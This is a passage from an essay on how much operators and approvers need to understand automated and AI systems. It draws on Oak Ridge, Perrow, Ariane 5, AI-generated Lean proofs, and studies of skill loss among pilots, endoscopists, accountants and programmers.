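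Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that no system could function without human variability. That is too strong for a small, stable task such as sorting letters with printed postcodes, which machines do for long periods without anyone improvising. The claim is more convincing for hospitals, where conditions change from one patient to the next. Hollnagel and Dekker advise studying ordinary days by asking workers what gets in their way and why their method makes sense to them. An office that uses AI agents could also measure how often employees are right to refuse a payment. The software already records every refusal, so someone could investigate a sample a few months later.

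## Whether operators must understand the overall outcome

An employee who reviews insurance payments has to recognise a doubtful one. They may not need to know how the agents earlier in the process work together, or how a year of approvals affects customers and the company. Most people know little of this kind about the organisations they work for, and those organisations mostly function. But some large systems have failed because of connections that nobody on duty knew about, and some people have helped to make things they might have refused to make if they had known what they were for.

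### Four objects of understanding

People who say an operator should "understand the system" may mean the operator's own task, the machine's behaviour, the interactions between the parts, or the outcome.

Local understanding is knowing one's own task and the signals relevant to it, such as which claim summaries to send back. Understanding the machine's behaviour means knowing what it does with a given input and when it tends to be wrong. Understanding the interactions means knowing how the parts affect one another, for example that a mistyped postcode gives the wrong location to both the agent that checks the weather and the agent that looks for fraud. Outcome understanding is knowing what the whole system produces, for whom, and how one's own part contributes. In the claims office, that includes knowing which customers the process serves badly and whether anyone reviews payments after approval.

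A person can understand what a system produces, how one of its parts behaves, or what state it is in without understanding the others. A customer of a claims office knows what it produces but nothing about how. The developer of the office's fraud agent may know in detail how the agent behaves but never have seen a summary. Situation awareness concerns the present state of a process, so an operator can know that the pressure is rising, and why, without knowing what the plant makes.

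Understanding also comes in degrees. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), a paper on how engineers justify decisions about critical systems, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that someone who understands a topic can use what they know to explain, predict and act, not merely recite it. Elgin adds that understanding often relies on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. For example, a metro map gets nearly every distance wrong, but passengers find their way better with it than with an accurate map. A few true-enough sentences about a system may therefore amount to outcome understanding, even for someone who couldn't build any part of it.

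### The case for local understanding

The argument that local understanding is enough assumes that no one can understand all of a large system. Leonard Read, who ran an American free-market foundation, illustrated this in "I, Pencil" (1958). Making a pencil takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists and metalworkers, and the people who supply them with saws, rope and coffee. Nobody knows how to do all of it, not even the president of the pencil company. Friedrich Hayek had given a more general reason in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and it would go out of date before a central office could collect it all.

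The premise is true of detailed knowledge, but not of knowledge of the outcome. The president of the pencil company can't smelt zinc, but knows what a pencil is for and who buys it. Anyone could explain this to a logger in a minute. Read remarks that many of the people involved don't want a pencil and may not know what one is, which shows that they can do their work without this knowledge, but not that it would be too much for them.

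The next premise is that prices, rules, interfaces and checks can coordinate people who each know only part of the situation. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. The price rises, and users economise without needing to know which happened. Software interfaces work similarly. A programmer who calls a payment function has to know what it accepts and returns, but not how banks settle the transfer.

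However, prices reflect only the costs that somebody pays. If a smelter poisons a river and nobody charges it for the damage, tin stays cheap and its users have no reason to buy less. Rules and interfaces are similarly limited, because they cover only the conditions their designers thought of.

People also coordinate by trusting one another. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or judged all the evidence for its result. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower is the group. Both conflict with the ideal of thinking for oneself, and Hardwig accepted that it is often more rational to defer to an expert. But deference is rational only if there is good reason to believe that the expert is competent and honest and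 has the evidence. In Hardwig's example, at least one physicist had and understood each piece of evidence.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a group that solved a problem before any of its members had seen the solution. He was recording the navigation team on a large US Navy ship when the ship lost steam pressure, and then its gyrocompass, on the way into San Diego harbour. The gyrocompass had let sailors read a landmark's true direction directly from their sights. Without it, the team had to calculate each direction by adding four numbers: the magnetic compass heading, a correction for the ship's magnetism, a correction for the earth's magnetism, and the landmark's angle from the bow.

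Two men shared the arithmetic, which involved adding four numbers for each landmark. At first they took the numbers in varying orders and got in each other's way, but after roughly thirty calculations they settled into a stable division of labour. The first three numbers add up to the ship's true heading, which is the same for every landmark sighted at one moment. With three landmarks, adding all four numbers each time takes nine additions, while working out the heading once and reusing it takes five. Nobody had planned the division of labour, which emerged as each man adjusted to what the other had just done.

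This is good evidence that people can reorganise a system without first understanding how its parts interact, but poor evidence that they don't need to understand the overall outcome. Everyone in that team knew they were fixing the position of a ship that had to stay off the rocks, and they could tell a good fix from a bad one by whether the three lines on the chart met. Without that shared test, the two men could have settled just as smoothly into a division of labour that gave wrong answers.

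The last premise is that such systems work. Pencils are cheap, and airliners built by thousands of firms nearly always land safely. But these premises imply only that no operator has to know everything. To conclude that operators don't need to know the outcome, one must also assume that the prices, rules and checks leave out nothing important, and that someone will notice if they ever do.

### The calutron operators

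The uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War is an extreme example of operators understanding their own task but not its outcome. The plant's calutrons used large magnets to separate out the kind of uranium that could power a bomb. The operators, many of them young women who had recently left high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles in the correct range. Supervisors taught them which knob to turn and forbade them to talk about the work. Most learned what they had been making only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

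Kenneth Nichols, the army officer in charge of the district, wrote in his memoirs that the operators were producing more than the physicists who had developed the machines. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the calutron, agreed to a race between the two groups, and the operators won. By Nichols's account, the physicists couldn't resist investigating small movements of the dials, whereas the operators just corrected them.

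For routine operation, this evidence is about as strong as a single anecdote can be. Operators who didn't know what they were making did better than experts who did, and some of the experts' knowledge was a distraction. But a race measures only output during the race. If a physicist's investigations reduced one month's production by 5% and then permanently raised production by 2%, the physicist would lose a one-month race but be ahead in total output by the fourth month.

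The operators also took over the machines only after physicists had run them to remove the faults. Rules about adjusting knobs could not have fixed the first magnets when they short-circuited in late 1943. Engineers had to open the magnets, find out what was wrong with the coils, and send the magnets back to the manufacturer.

Another episode at Oak Ridge shows the danger of limiting knowledge too strictly. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1975 lecture that his colleague Emilio Segrè had inspected the uranium plants and found staff handling large tanks of uranium solution. Enriched uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in a much smaller quantity than a bomb requires. Because of the secrecy, the people who arranged the storage didn't know this. Batches that were harmless alone could have been deadly if stored too close together. The army at first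 resisted telling the plant's staff how neutrons behave, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted. Feynman explained it to the staff, who then redesigned parts of the plant.

A list of permitted distances might have been enough for the workers who moved the tanks. The engineers who drew up such lists needed to understand how batches interacted, because distances that were safe for one arrangement of tanks and pipes might not be safe for another. Neither group strictly needed to know about the bomb to store the uranium safely, but without that knowledge they could not decide whether they wanted to help build it.

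### Competent wholes and ignorant parts

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle devised a thought experiment that resembles the calutron plant with only one worker. Someone who can't read Chinese sits behind a closed door with an English rulebook. When notes in Chinese arrive under the door, the worker looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and pushes the answer back. Readers outside believe they are corresponding with a fluent speaker. Searle used this Chinese room to argue that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

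The systems reply to Searle holds that the worker is only one component, like a single region of a brain, and that the whole system of worker, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the worker could memorise the rulebook and do everything mentally. The whole system would then be inside one person, who still wouldn't know what any of the notes meant. Defenders of the reply can say that this person's head now contains two systems, one that understands Chinese and one that understands only English. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

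Both sides accept, however, that the room gives good answers although the person in it understands none of them. A system can therefore work well without the person inside it understanding what it does, which is enough to support the case for local understanding in ordinary conditions. But the thought experiment also depends on a perfect rulebook. If the language changed or a page went missing, the worker couldn't fix the rules and might not notice that the answers had become nonsense. Correcting the book would take someone who knows Chinese, as writing it did.

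Even if the systems reply is right that the room as a whole understands the notes, that understanding would not inform the worker's choices. If the notes were instructions for a robbery, the worker would go on copying shapes, with no reason to stop.

### Failures between the parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the Three Mile Island accident, explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some failures are so hard for operators to understand. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if its steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems with both properties, however careful the staff were, so he called these accidents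 normal.

A nuclear power plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others. A claims office that uses AI agents is closer to the university, as long as an employee can set a doubtful case aside until the next day. It becomes more like the power plant if the software pays claims immediately and uses each day's payments to adjust the fraud check.

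When parts of a system interact in unplanned ways, people near the fault need to understand enough to improvise. If the system is also tightly coupled, they have no time to improvise and must follow drilled responses that someone at the centre decided in advance. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both needs, so he wanted to abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of training their operators better.

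Other researchers have found Perrow's theory too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied American aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have fewer serious accidents than the theory would suggest. The theory is also hard to test, because it gives no exact measure of complexity or coupling, and an analyst who knows that a system has failed may rate it higher on both. But the carriers don't support the case for local understanding. Their crews talk constantly about what the others are doing, check each other's work, and in an emergency let the person who knows most take charge, whatever their rank. Their safety record depends partly on a shared knowledge of how the parts fit together, which they work hard to maintain.

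Interactions also explain how every local check can pass while the result is wrong. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, so one number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it. The main unit and its identical backup both shut down, as their specification required after such an error, and the rocket was lost less than a minute into its flight. The unit had met its requirements, but they didn't include the new rocket's flight path.

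The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Seven agents, as in Allianz's Australian office, can interact in 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Testing each agent by itself examines none of these combinations. A company should also test the whole process from end to end, but that requires someone who knows what a correct overall result looks like and which unusual cases to try.

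### Knowing enough to refuse

People can't object to what a system produces if they don't know what it is. The calutron operators could have left Oak Ridge because of the mud or the secrecy, but not because they objected to an atomic bomb. Some of the scientists knew about the bomb and did object. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. In July 1945, about 70 scientists in Chicago signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. The petition had no effect, so knowing the outcome doesn't guarantee influence over it. Many operators might have stayed even if they had known, and some later said they were proud of the work.

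The same division appeared in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning. When Google's employees learned in 2018 that their company was helping, thousands signed a protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Intercept later reported that online workers, some earning about a dollar an hour, had labelled images for the project. They apparently didn't know what the images were for, and the task would have looked much like labelling pictures for a map.

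Unlike the argument about accidents, this argument for understanding the outcome applies even if the system works perfectly. It also requires operators to know much less. Someone deciding whether to label images for a military project needs to know who will use them and for what, but nothing about neural networks.

There are limits to how much workers can know or be told about the results of their work. A logger can't find out where every plank goes, and an employer can't list every possible use of a product. It seems reasonable to expect employers to disclose the intended use and any serious harm they already know about. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, as many people believed it was in 1944, but it takes away the workers' choice, and good production figures don't make up for that.

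### The software understanding gap

The owners of critical systems can lack understanding as much as their operators do. Four American government bodies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, named this problem in *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (CISA, January 2025). They define software understanding as the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they work, and are safe and secure, in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The gap arises because manufacturers build software faster than they can understand it. The agencies blame decades of investment in producing software without similar investment in analysing it.

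Owners test systems extensively before putting them into service. According to CISA, these checks still miss dangerous behaviour, so owners also rely on suppliers' assurances that they followed secure practices, lists of the components in a product, and monitoring of the software while it runs. All three are useful but indirect. For example, a list of components narrows the search for the cause of a fault, but it doesn't explain how two components interacted to produce it.

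One of the agencies' examples fits the definition well. In 2007, twelve F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when they crossed the International Date Line, which triggered an unexpected software condition. A computer on board crashed, and the aircraft lost navigation, fuel and communication systems. Others fit less well, such as the ransomware attack that stopped an American fuel pipeline in 2021. Those attackers got in with a stolen password to an old account, so a perfect analysis of the pipeline's software wouldn't have kept them out. The document is a call for government action, framed as a race with China, and it gives no measure of how large the gap is or how fast it is growing.

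Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) reports a more hopeful view from a workshop of experts, a vast majority of whom thought that tools for understanding software could become 10 to 100 times better or more, and that the obstacles were largely non-technical. The experts were judging the promise of their own field, so the range is best read as an opinion. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) applies the agencies' concern to NASA's own missions and to the staff who must certify its software.

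The agencies' definition concerns the machine's behaviour and its interactions, and a tool could do much of the verification. A proof that a program meets its specification would narrow the gap even if no person could follow the proof. Bloomfield welcomes such proofs but points out that someone still has to judge whether the mathematical model fits the real system, how far to trust the tools that produced the proof, and how to explain the result to the people who will decide whether to use the system. The Ariane software could have been proved to meet the Ariane 4 requirements and still have failed on Ariane 5.

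### Making approvers show that they understand

In safety engineering, an approver usually relies on an assurance case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a particular use. Bloomfield traces the purpose of these cases to principles like those of the British nuclear regulator, under which the people who accept a risk should understand it. Software can now write the case without giving them that understanding. The danger is that an approver receives a longer, more consistent and better-written case than before but knows less about the plant.

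People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Asking approvers whether they understand what they are approving therefore tells you little, and asking them to explain it is a much better test.

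Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis would set out why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision, including which simplifications it relies on and what evidence would overturn it. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved would state what they understand about the system, the evidence and the remaining doubts, in a form that others can challenge. Reviewers might test an approver's understanding by inserting a plausible but faulty argument into the material, asking the approver to explain the formal argument as a plain narrative, or asking them to defend the decision without AI tools.

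Nobody has yet tried this in practice, and Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary. The statement could become a formality that an AI model drafts and a manager signs. The tests are more promising than the documents because an approver can't delegate a conversation so easily. But they take time, and a company under pressure to release a product would probably drop them first. Bloomfield acknowledges that for systems too large for one approver, an Understanding Basis would have to represent understanding spread over several roles and organisations, but doesn't yet explain how.

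Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that operators need to understand less about the machine and more about the situation. Some systems are opaque in practice, because they are too large to inspect or their users lack the training, and some are opaque in principle, because nobody could fully understand them. Most large AI models are both. Wood and Rebera argue that people can still use these systems responsibly if they have good judgement, good character and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do. In one example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons no user could have predicted. A human checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action.

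The example is convincing, but the human relied on more than judgement. They also had the video, an independent source of evidence that was easier to read than the machine's reasoning. An approver who sees only a threat score has no more evidence than Bainbridge's plant monitor, however wise they are. Minimal sufficient knowledge therefore depends on what else a person can look at. Someone who can check the result directly may need to know very little about the machine. Without that check, a person needs to know when the machine fails, which is hard to learn if the machine is opaque.

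### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics has recently produced clear cases of correct results that few or no people understand. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Gamburd wrote about it shortly afterwards in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody had publicly said they had read it all.

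The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was even harder to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean made with Claude, without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke and put the true length at 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). At ten pages every working day, one person would need about 24 years to read it.

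The certification answered four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, which Torres lists: whether the formal statement matches the conjecture that mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. A computer can do most of this work, but answering the first question still requires people who know exactly what the theorem says. Mathematicians are in the opposite position to the calutron operators, since they know precisely what this system has produced but hardly anything about how its steps lead there.

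Whether mathematicians need to understand a result depends on what mathematics is for. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and revises it repeatedly. Someone must also verify the solutions and explain them well, and mathematicians must then absorb the ideas into their own work and finally into textbooks. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the rest, because the only way to solve a hard problem was to understand it. AI can now solve problems and verify solutions far faster than people can explain and absorb them. Tao concludes that mathematicians should treat a proof as unfinished until somebody can explain it well, even when a computer has checked every line.

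Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, publicly made a similar case. In their declaration, published on Tao's blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. They warn that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which students and new ideas develop, since both develop through the long effort of working through a problem.

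Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of this but not with the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, but others, including Gowers, want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. For them, an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still achieve a good part of what they wanted.

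Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises another objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that human mathematics had already grown beyond what one person can understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that mathematicians will likewise work together to interpret the machines' proofs.

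The comparison overlooks a difference illustrated by Hardwig's physicists. When people wrote every part of a long proof, someone had understood each part, and others could ask that person about it. Gamburd finds the same in earlier computer proofs. In the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, a computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. When AI agents write a proof that nobody reads, the chain of trust may end at a proof checker instead of a person. A successful check is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't help anyone understand why it is true.

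Nguyen may still be right about the future. Mathematicians can study a finished proof, and AI may help shorten and explain it. Gamburd doubts this will happen by itself, because developers train their models on the checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. Developers could reward clarity as well, but they would need a way to measure it, and a proof can read smoothly without teaching anything. Tao points out that a human author's awkward remarks and unusually careful lemmas show readers where the difficulty lies, and that too much polishing removes them.

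### Explaining the work on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is enforcing the demand for understanding by requiring a video with every paper submitted for 2027. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions after a talk, and answering questions is a large part of a conference's purpose.

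STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute talk on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties. At least one author must present and be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rule is easy to administer and should expose authors who understand nothing. It will catch fewer of those who understand a little, because an author can rehearse a script written by an AI model, and viewers can't ask questions during a recording. Only one author has to speak, so the others may know much less. The rule could also penalise people who understand their work but present it badly. A short live interview would be a better test, but it would take a lot of work to interview authors for the 1,200 to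 1,600 submissions that the committee thought likely. STOC describes all its new rules as experiments.

These arguments apply only partly to operators. Understanding is a large part of what mathematics is meant to produce, so a correct result without it is incomplete. A policyholder whose freezer failed wants the right payment, and gains nothing if the employee can also explain the weather agent. An engineer who relies on a verified theorem is in much the same position. The arguments apply better to people who approve a system or have to repair it, because, like the STOC authors, they will face questions that nobody wrote down in advance.

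### What each task requires

How much an operator needs to understand depends on the task, how fast problems can spread, and whether the operator can reach someone who knows more. A claims employee who finds that two agents have used different storm dates can hold the payment and call a developer. A flight crew can't pause the flight, so they must know more themselves. Operators deciding whether to take part, however, can't rely on a colleague's understanding in place of their own.

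| Task | Understanding needed | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine running | Local understanding, including the signs that a case is outside the normal range | The operator |
| Diagnosing a new fault | The machine's behaviour and the interactions between parts, and enough about the outcome to recognise a wrong result | Specialists the operator can reach in time; the operator too, if trouble spreads within seconds or minutes |
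| Approving deployment | The outcome, the main interactions, and the limits of the evidence, well enough to explain them and answer questions | The person who approves, supported by specialists who can each explain their part |
| Deciding whether to take part | What the system produces, for whom, and any serious harm its owners know about; no technical detail | Everyone asked to contribute, including operators and people who label data |

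## Loss of skill

An employee can know exactly what a claims office produces and still be unable to settle a claim by hand. Someone who assessed claims for ten years and now only approves summaries may be slow and unsure at assessing them. A recruit who joined after the office automated the work never learned how to do it. The company might also redesign the job so that anyone can do it after a week's training, and lower the pay to match. People call all three changes "deskilling", although the first is a trained worker losing a skill, the second is a new worker never learning it, and the third is the job no longer requiring it.

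### Decay, missed learning and deskilling

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. An employer can also end up without a skill because its workers never learned it. Deskilling, strictly speaking, is a change in a job that makes it require and teach less skill. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made deskilling a central topic in the study of work. Braverman argued that managers deliberately separate the planning of work from its execution, which gives them control of the planning and lets them hire lower-paid workers for the rest.

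Because of this older meaning, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "skill erosion" for unintended losses. The term covers both decay and hindered learning, which need different evidence and remedies.

| Kind of loss | Evidence that would establish it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Decay in a trained person | Tests of the same people before and after they stop practising | Regular practice |
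| A skill never acquired | Tests, without the machine, of people who learned with it and people who learned without it | Different training, or a tool that makes the learner do more |
| Deskilling of the job | Records of what the job requires, how long training takes and what it pays | A different division of work |

A refresher course may restore an experienced claims assessor's speed, but a recruit hasn't yet learned the skill that the course is meant to restore. A fall in pay for claims staff may mean that the job needs less skill than before, but it doesn't show that any assessor has become worse at it.

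Automation sometimes raises the skill a job requires, rather than lowering it as Braverman described. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) found that a job comes to require more expertise if automation removes its simpler tasks, and less if it removes the expert ones. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple tasks, so their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks, so their wages fell and their numbers rose.

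### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are good subjects for research on skill loss because they all learn to fly by hand before automation takes over most of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator, switching off different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying.

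The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and move the controls. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. Even so, the pilots usually kept to their assigned courses, altitudes and speeds. They had the most trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

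The thinking skills needed for manual flight had declined more. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot made no errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

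The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that announces them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but they didn't always respond correctly. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their altitude, although the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

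Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, tend to last once people have learned them well, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation. An experiment published in 1971 found the same difference in pilots who hadn't flown for four months.

The 2014 study is weaker evidence of decay than it seems, because nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the researchers relied on the pilots' recollection that their early training had been thorough. Hand-flying skill may also have decayed more than the results suggest, since the study counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann (2016) measured precision more finely in 126 airline pilots and found that those with less recent practice flew manual approaches less accurately.

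Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the simulator flights made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their skills if they let the computer run without actively following what it is doing. But easily distracted pilots may navigate badly on the day of the test without having lost any skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some pilots to follow the computer closely for months and then compare them with the rest.

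### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied decay, in the sense used here, by asking what happens when doctors who have been using such software work without it.

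Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

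The researchers point out that several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance.

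Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to the software and paid less attention on days without it. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. That shift could be worthwhile, but only while the software is on. The effect on patients is also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their work as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

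A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
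|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their higher rate after the software was removed seems to have arisen because doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the examinations then. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, they found no clear gain or loss in the group's rate after the removal.

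The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. In that case, it was either a change in habits of attention or a decline in skill so slight that ordinary practice repaired it.

The Norwegian trial also does not rule out deskilling. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss.

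*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covers three years at one hospital in Japan. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI, and adenoma detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, although they might have improved over three years anyway. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected their results, and they urge caution.

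In the October review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding as an early signal but does not consider the Norwegian trial. That trial makes the case for a lasting loss of skill even weaker. A temporary drop remains plausible when doctors switch between working with and without AI, and it would matter to patients examined on days when the software is off.

### An accounting firm without its software

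Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm where software had for years handled fixed-asset accounting, which involves tracking long-term assets such as machines and buildings and spreading their cost over the years of use. When managers replaced the software with a less automated system, the accountants found that they could no longer do the work. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, this caused major problems for clients. The firm had to rebuild the knowledge while those clients waited.

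The researchers describe a vicious circle. As accountants rely on the software, they pay less attention to what it is doing, stop maintaining their own competence, and check its results less carefully. As their knowledge weakens, they rely on the software even more. The circle can go unnoticed for years because the software keeps producing correct accounts. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

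This is a single case, which the researchers reconstructed after the fact. The loss probably involved more than the decay of individual skills. A firm can lose a skill even if nobody forgets it, because over several years some accountants leave and their replacements learn the software instead of the accounting.

The loss also has to be weighed against years of cheaper accounting. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard. The manager may be right about the benefit, since a few bad months could cost less than a decade of manual work, but may not have counted what the clients lost.

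### People who never learn

In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar software library called Trio. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

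The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves. People also need debugging skills to check an agent's code, so this result matters for supervision as well as programming.

Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, scored 65% or more. This suggests that how people used the assistant mattered, but they chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may learn more under any conditions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and measured what people learned when first using a library. Someone who goes on to use the library daily may catch up.

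Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's design affects learning in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of it that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied this tutor version with solutions and common mistakes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

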